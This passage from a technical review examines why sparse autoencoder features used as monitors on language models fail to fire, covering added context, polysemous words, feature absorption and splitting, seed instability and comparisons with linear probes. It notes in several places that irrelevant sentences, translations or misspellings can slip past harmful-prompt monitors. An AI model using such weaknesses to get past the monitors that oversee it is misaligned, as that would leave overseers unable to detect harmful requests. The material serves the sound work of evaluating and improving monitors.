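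In Gemma, adding context or wrappers tended to shift the total towards "harmful" compared with the small edits, for both harmless and harmful prompts. A monitor with that bias would raise more false alarms on wrapped text but miss fewer harmful prompts.

These classifiers are a much easier case than a monitor built on one feature, because they weight 415 features in Gemma and 862 in Llama, and the others can make up for one that stops firing. Mei and Ma don't report how often a single labelled feature, such as one for harmful requests, stops firing after an irrelevant sentence is added. The 47% in the table covers all active features, many of which have little to do with the prompt's topic.

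### The same word with another meaning

The surrounding text can also change what a word means, and a feature for one meaning should not fire when the word has another. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between someone's teeth.

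For each pair, they found the feature that was most active on the shared word in each sentence. An SAE passes if this feature is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. All the words are single tokens in GPT-2 small, the model they used, so a difference in tokens can't help the SAE tell the meanings apart.

Accuracy increased with SAE width up to about 49,000 features, then levelled off. ReLU SAEs did better overall than JumpReLU ones, and TopK SAEs did worst. An SAE that reconstructs activations more efficiently therefore does not necessarily separate meanings better. The TopK SAEs in this comparison had large budgets of 96 to 384 features per token, so the ranking might not hold for the smaller budgets that other studies use.

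Minegishi and colleagues also found that SAEs on deeper layers, from about the sixth, more often had different strongest features for different meanings of a word. They call this rate specificity and conclude that the model works out the meaning gradually. This is plausible, but some of the rise could come from a general sensitivity to context. In Bolik and colleagues' experiment, features became more sensitive to an added adjective in deeper layers, even though the noun kept its meaning. Minegishi and colleagues also note that an SAE whose features fire at random gets the highest possible specificity, because its strongest feature is almost never the same twice. Measuring how often the strongest feature differs between uses with the same meaning, layer by layer, would show how much of the rise is unrelated to meaning.

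Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge a second weakness in the test, which is that the strongest feature may not represent the word's meaning. They looked at which next words each feature makes more likely. For "space", these words fit the meaning, with "flight" and "gravity" in the astronaut example and "Layout" and "vacated" in the gap example. For "ball" meaning a formal dance, the top results included "oons" and "istics", the endings of "balloons" and "ballistics". That feature seems to respond to the letters "ball" as the start of a longer word. The SAE still passes on this pair because a different feature is strongest when "ball" refers to sport.

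A monitor needs a stricter test. The feature for the dance could be the strongest one in a sentence about dancing and still fire weakly in a sentence about football. That would pass here but cause a false alarm in use. The tester should record whether that feature fires at all on the other meaning.

Some features fail this stricter test. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on "cookies" both in recipes and in text about web browsers. A user who saw only recipes among its top examples would probably label it "baking" and then get false alarms on privacy notices that mention cookies. Another feature fires on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and a third fires on "flash" both as a sudden event and as the name of Adobe's software. In each case, a new training method that penalises features for being combinations of others produced separate features for the two meanings.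 These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mixed features are.

Groups of features can identify a meaning even when no single feature does so reliably. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses a related method to split the score that a model gives a possible next word, such as "bug", into contributions from separate features. With eight features per meaning, the method identified the intended meaning in new sentences 90%, 92% and 80% of the time in three models. The models therefore distinguish the meanings, and a tester who finds one feature firing on both insects and software faults could look for a combination that separates them.

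### When a feature should respond to its surroundings

A feature that fires on the token "bank" in every sentence is unaffected by its surroundings, but it represents neither a riverbank nor a financial institution. Context-independence should be judged by concept rather than spelling, so a feature for financial institutions should not fire when "bank" means a riverbank.

It is harder to say what should happen to a word's features when the surrounding text adds detail without changing the word's meaning. One view is that a word's meaning is made up of separate parts, so that "king" combines something like masculine, royal and leader. On this view, the features on "shovel" should still fire when "yellow" is added. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers whether SAEs support this view and defends the alternative, holism, on which a word gets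 its meaning from its relations to other words. If holism describes a language model's vectors correctly, there may be no fixed set of shovel features that every sentence about shovels must contain.

This is a reason not to expect every feature to keep firing after every addition, and it makes a lost-latent rate of 50% less surprising. But a particular feature's label can still be too broad. If the label is "garden tools", a user will expect the feature to fire on a yellow shovel, however the model represents one. If the feature doesn't, a label such as "a tool named without further description" would fit it better, and users wouldn't then rely on it to find all the tools in a text.

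The right result therefore depends on what the feature is supposed to detect. Here are two possible definitions of an earthquake feature:

| Text | "Mentions an earthquake" | "Reports that an earthquake happened" |
|---|---|---|
| The school closed after a strong earthquake. | fires | fires |
| The same sentence after a remark about an office window | fires | fires |
| There was no earthquake. | fires | silent |
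| She sells earthquake insurance. | fires | silent |
| The election was a political earthquake. | silent | silent |

Under both definitions, the remark about the window should not change the feature's activation. This row is the most important one for a monitor, because anyone who wants to avoid detection can add an irrelevant sentence without changing the request.

Word order also limits what a feature can distinguish. In "There was no earthquake", the model has already processed "no" when it reaches "earthquake", so a feature for real earthquakes could stay inactive. In "The earthquake never happened", the denial comes after "earthquake" and can't affect the feature's activation on that word, so firing there isn't a mistake. Similarly, nothing before "bank" in "The bank was steep" shows which meaning is intended. A fair test puts the clues before the word, or repeats the word after them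 and measures the feature's activation on the repeated word.

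## What a failure to fire reveals

When an earthquake feature does not fire on a text about an earthquake, the cause may lie in the feature, the language model, the label or the tester's measurement. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a few extra measurements usually help narrow down which one is responsible.

### The model, the measurement and the label

Sometimes a feature doesn't fire because the model hasn't recognised the text, in which case the model can't define or translate the altered word when asked. Sometimes the tester has read the wrong token or layer, and the feature fires elsewhere in the same text, or a similar feature fires in an SAE for another layer. Both causes are easy to rule out, and neither is evidence against the feature.

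The label may also be broader than the feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that was labelled as identifying mentions of living rooms. It separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from other sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. In a test of the phrase in 15 languages, the feature was weaker in all of them than in English and didn't fire on the French at all, so "living rooms, mostly in English" would have been a more accurate label.

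If a label is too broad, the misses tend to follow a pattern. For example, the feature may miss all the French sentences or all those without a certain word. If the misses look random, the label may be completely wrong. In the same SAE, a feature that picked out things connected with Italy was labeled as being about researchers and scientific authors.

### Absorption

A more specific feature can fire in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) called this "feature absorption" and studied it using the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always known. They found the model's "starts with S" direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

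In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A feature for "short" and its variants fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes about as much along that direction. Setting this feature to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. Once the "starts with S" part was removed from the feature's direction, setting it to zero had little effect.

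Training an SAE to use few active features favors this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction p, and everything else about "short" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. Its activation on "short" is then p + c. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features, each with an activation of 1. If the "short" feature has the direction (p + c)/√2, that feature alone reconstructs p + c exactly, with an activation of √2. This lowers the sum of activations, which the L1 penalty is based on, from 2 to about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, it frees a place for another feature.

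The general feature now has to stay off for "short". Its encoder can do this by computing x · (p − c), which is 1 when the activation x is p and 0 when it is p + c. The general feature now covers fewer cases, but the reconstruction is as good as before.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature could occur only alongside a general one, the SAE merged the two directions and switched off the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

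A concept and its translations are related in this way, since every "terremoto" is a mention of an earthquake. If "terremoto" is common enough in the SAE's training data to get its own feature, that feature could absorb the earthquake direction, and the general earthquake feature would then not fire on the Spanish word. Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters, so this is a prediction.

They found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features, which matches what Tian and colleagues found about sensitivity. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the main feature is completely silent and a single substitute has a much larger effect than any other feature. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to training objectives that treat each sample separately,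 and reports less of it after adding a term that rewards consistency across samples.

### Splitting and concepts that don't fit one feature

An SAE can also divide a concept among several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Each feature alone misses many words that start with the letter, but together they cover them well. To detect such splits, the researchers checked whether a classifier improved noticeably with one more feature. Splitting does less harm than absorption because the parts are easy to find and combine.

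A broad feature can also replace narrow ones. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a case where one feature for fruit fires instead of separate features for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose k of these fruits are present and each has some detail of its own, of size α. Using only the fruit feature saves k − 1 active features but loses the details, so it costs less when the penalty λ per active feature is above

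α²k / (k − 1)

With two fruits and α = 0.5, that happens above 0.5. With α = 0.1 it happens above 0.02, so an SAE will drop small distinctions first. A tester should therefore look for both broader and narrower substitutes for the missing feature.

Some concepts may not fit a single feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the days of the week, which models represent as points around a circle. The paper argues that every type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged. ReLU and JumpReLU features suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from everything else, while TopK suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. An SAE will tend to miss concepts that don't fit its assumption, even when the model represents them well.

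### Features that follow the output

Some features relate more to what the model is about to write than to what it has read. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Arad and colleagues that distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which recognisably affect what the model writes.

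An output feature for earthquakes might fire on "an" in "The school closed after an", where the model predicts "earthquake" next, but not on the word itself. It could also miss "terremoto" in a Spanish report but fire as the model begins to write "earthquake" in an English summary. Testing the feature on both the report and the summary would reveal this. Output features may be one reason Karne's miss rates on Serbian rose in the later layers, although Karne did not test for them.

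### Four checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The feature's pre-activation, or its rank in a TopK SAE, shows whether it narrowly missed the cutoff. If the value is clearly higher than on matched negative controls, the feature responded to the concept but too weakly to fire. A low value is harder to interpret because the concept may be either absent or absorbed. In the "short" example, absorption gives the general feature a value of zero even though the word starts with "S".

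Next, the tester looks for features that fire in place of the expected one. To find them, the tester runs the SAE on the missed text and on a control that differs only in the concept, such as the same sentence with "flood". Features that fire only on the missed text are the candidates. One narrow feature suggests absorption, and several partial ones suggest splitting.

A linear probe trained on the activations the SAE reads shows whether the concept can be decoded from them. Training the probe on English sentences and testing it on Spanish ones shows whether the two languages share a direction for the concept. If the probe fails on Spanish, a second probe trained on Spanish can show whether the model represents the concept differently in that language. Testing a probe on both the original activations and the SAE's reconstruction shows whether the SAE has lost the information.

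If both probes fail, this suggests that the model doesn't represent the concept at that point, but doesn't prove it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an artificial example with three concepts, in which the training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third. Linear probes can then fail on the unseen combination of the first and third.

The last check is to change the feature's value and see whether the output changes, because a feature can track something that the model never uses. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions. One feature fired exactly when a sequence needed one more expression to be complete. Setting it to a high, zero or negative value did not change how many expressions the model wrote. If a feature has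 no effect on the output, its failure to fire is poor evidence about what the model will do.

This check can fail in later layers. Chanin and colleagues could no longer measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention had already copied the information about the first letter to later tokens, so changing the original token had little effect.

### One miss, traced to its cause

Suppose an SAE for layer 12 of a 26-layer model has an earthquake feature with a threshold of 1.5. Its activation is 6.0 on the last word of "The school stayed closed for a week after the earthquake", but it doesn't fire on any token of the Spanish translation. The model translates "terremoto" correctly, and similar features in the neighbouring layers don't fire on it either. The cause probably isn't that the model doesn't know the word, or that the tester checked the wrong token or layer.

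The feature's pre-activation is 0.1 on "terremoto" (earthquake) and 0.2 on "inundación" (flood) in the same sentence, so a threshold low enough for it to fire on "terremoto" would also make it fire on "inundación". One other feature, labeled "Spanish news vocabulary", fires on "terremoto" with an activation of 12 but doesn't fire on "inundación".

The tester trains a probe on English sentences about earthquakes and other events, and the probe correctly classifies 38 of 40 Spanish sentences. The probe's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the earthquake feature's direction and 0.35 with the Spanish feature's. The earthquake feature therefore contributes 6.0 × 0.75 = 4.5 along the probe's direction in English, and the Spanish feature contributes 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 in Spanish.

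Finally, the tester adds "In English, this disaster is called an" after the Spanish sentence, and the model gives "earthquake" a probability of 80%. Removing the Spanish feature's contribution at "terremoto" lowers this to 15%. Removing all of that contribution except the part along the probe's direction lowers it only to 76%. The Spanish feature has evidently absorbed the earthquake direction. An alarm that sounds when either feature fires would catch this sentence, but the tester would have to remeasure its false-alarm rate, because the Spanish feature may fire on other words too.

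| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not recognise the text | It can't define or translate the word | Correct or decode the text first |
| Wrong token or layer | The feature fires on another token, or a similar one fires in another layer | Read every token; change layers |
| Label too broad | Misses share a language or wording | Narrow the label |
| Absorption | A narrower feature fires and contains the concept's direction | Watch both features, or use a probe |
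| Splitting | Several features each cover part of the concept | Combine them |
| Score below the cutoff | The pre-activation is well above its level on controls | Lower the cutoff or use the raw score |
| Feature follows the output | It fires just before the model writes the concept | Relabel it; test it on the answer |
| SAE lost the concept | A probe works on the activations but not on the reconstruction | Use another SAE or the probe |

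### Features that only one training run finds

A miss may also be specific to one SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

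SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward networks, shared only 30% of their features between training runs. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These percentages depend heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider SAEs and in those with larger active budgets, and more after longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the widest SAEs also had twice the active budget. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an SAE with only 15 features. The 30% is therefore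 a poor estimate for small SAEs, but most SAEs used for monitoring or labelling are large.

A feature found in only one of two SAEs can still be meaningful. One such feature in Pythia had a label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the label predicted its activity well (0.865), yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Each training run apparently finds some real patterns that another misses. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that frequent, clear features tend to recur, and that broad groups of related features may be more stable than individual features.

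A second SAE with a different seed is therefore a useful check. If its earthquake feature fires on "terremoto", the first SAE caused the miss. If both miss it, the cause is more likely to be the model or something the SAEs share, such as their training data. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the widely used public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among SAEs with different seeds.

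### Comparison with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

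Real activations are more structured than these, so the percentages may not apply to them. The bias towards common directions still matters for anyone testing rare concepts or rare ways of writing them, because an SAE with good reconstruction may have no feature for them.

In the same study, the partly random SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on labels, on classifying texts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact about a city while preserving others (0.73 against 0.72). SAEs with completely random decoder directions did worse at changing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62.

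In the most successful variant, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with one of the model's own directions that is perpendicular to the starting point. Because the limit leaves this much room for learning, the result is weak evidence that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

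It is stronger evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to validate a feature. A partly random SAE would also be a good control for tests with translations and misspellings. If its features keep firing on the altered text as often as an ordinary SAE's do, the test can't show that training found the model's concepts.

### Linear probes on unfamiliar text

A linear probe trained on the model's activations can also detect a known concept, without using SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being translated or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The classifiers built on SAE features often did worse than the ordinary probes. Dropping features that looked irrelevant recovered a small part of the lost performance on some tasks. The larger problem was that relevant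 features, such as the one for living rooms, did not carry over to the changed texts.

Reading only the last token may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. On ordinary test texts, SAE classifiers that used the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. When they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too.

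Heindrich, Torr and colleagues got more mixed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025). They looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the kind of question used for training, the best features were right about 80% of the time and ordinary probes about 90%. Both were erratic on new kinds of question. For instance, several features and the probe did well on equations with missing variables, while a few features did considerably better than the probe on questions about celebrities.

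They also found that the SAE contained good features for some of the new question types, but they had missed these by selecting features on the original type. Combining several of the selected features worked no better on new types than using the best one alone. So when a feature fails to fire, the SAE may contain a better one that the tester didn't choose. This is a reason to include several languages and spellings in the practice set.

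Newer training methods may narrow the gap. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a clear improvement on unfamiliar data, but probes trained directly on the activations still did better. For a known concept with labelled examples, a linear probe is probably the better starting point. It needs the same tests with translations and misspellings, because its training doesn't guarantee that it will pass them.

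### What silence is worth to a monitor

How much a feature's failure to fire reveals depends on its sensitivity. Suppose that 10% of the texts a monitor reads contain the concept, and that the feature has a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If its sensitivity is 95%, a text on which it doesn't fire has only a 0.6% chance of containing the concept. If misspellings lower the sensitivity to 52.5%, that chance rises to 5.1%, about half the original 10%. A failure to fire is even weaker evidence that the concept is absent when someone chooses the wording to avoid detection.

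Firing can still be informative, because a feature that misses many cases may have few false positives. Such a feature can be used alongside other detectors, as long as nobody takes its failure to fire as proof that the concept is absent. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features in SAEs with few active features tended to be precise but to miss many words, while those in SAEs with many active features had the opposite problem. Mei and Ma set the thresholds of their harmful-prompt classifiers to allow at most 5% false positives on clean validation prompts, which helps explain why the classifiers missed so many harmful ones.

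### Steering with a feature that misses

A feature that misses many texts can still be useful for steering, because the user adds its direction to the activation whether or not the feature would have fired. Steering requires a direction with a predictable effect, but the Golden Gate Bridge chatbot didn't need its feature to recognise every mention of the bridge.

Few features seem to have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by removing the same feature in many different contexts and comparing the changes in the model's next-word scores. Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly organised effects, though usually along several directions. Features associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had widely scattered effects, probably because the word to be copied was different each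 time.

Simpler methods may also steer models better. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which prompting or fine-tuning a model to include a concept worked better than increasing an SAE feature's activation.

### Discovery or detection?

Peng and colleagues argue that results like these concern tasks where someone already knows the concept. When Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 chosen concepts, for example, four simpler methods did better than the SAE, including asking a language model. One reason, according to Peng and colleagues, is that an SAE's reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activations do. After similar negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

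The argument for SAEs is that a probe can't be trained for a concept nobody has thought of. An SAE produces a long list of candidate features, which researchers can compare with an outcome such as how many people click on a headline. In congressional speeches, this approach found features for tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of congressional inaction.

SAE features helped Kantamneni and colleagues uncover a flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written text, where the machine's texts more often ended with a full stop. The features also helped them find many wrongly labelled sentences in a standard grammar dataset. But ordinary probes could find both problems too, once the researchers looked at the texts on which the probes were most active. This only partly weakens the case for using SAEs to find such problems, because the probes already had a target, such as telling human text from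 machine text, and an SAE can separate several patterns that a single probe would mix together.

The division between discovering unknown concepts and detecting known ones isn't strict. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have shown increasingly positive results on known concepts, especially where cost matters.

Misses matter less for discovery than for detection, but they can still lead to wrong conclusions when they are more common in one group of texts than another. Suppose an English and a Spanish newspaper each publish 100 articles about earthquakes. An earthquake feature with a sensitivity of 95% in English and 50% in Spanish fires on 95 of the English articles and 50 of the Spanish ones, so a researcher could conclude that the English paper covers earthquakes almost twice as much. After using the feature to identify the topic, the researcher should recount the articles with a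 method tested in both languages.
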